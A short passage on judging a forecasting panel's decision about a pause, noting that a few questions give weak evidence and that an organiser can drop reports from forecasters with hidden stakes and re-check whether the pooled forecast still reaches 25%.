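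One pause would provide only a few such questions, and a forecaster who predicts the pause well may still have been wrong about the harm it was meant to prevent. The organiser can learn more about the decision by checking how the panel reached it. For example, if the organiser discovers that some forecasters hid a large stake in the pause, it can remove their reports and see whether the pooled forecast still reaches 25%.
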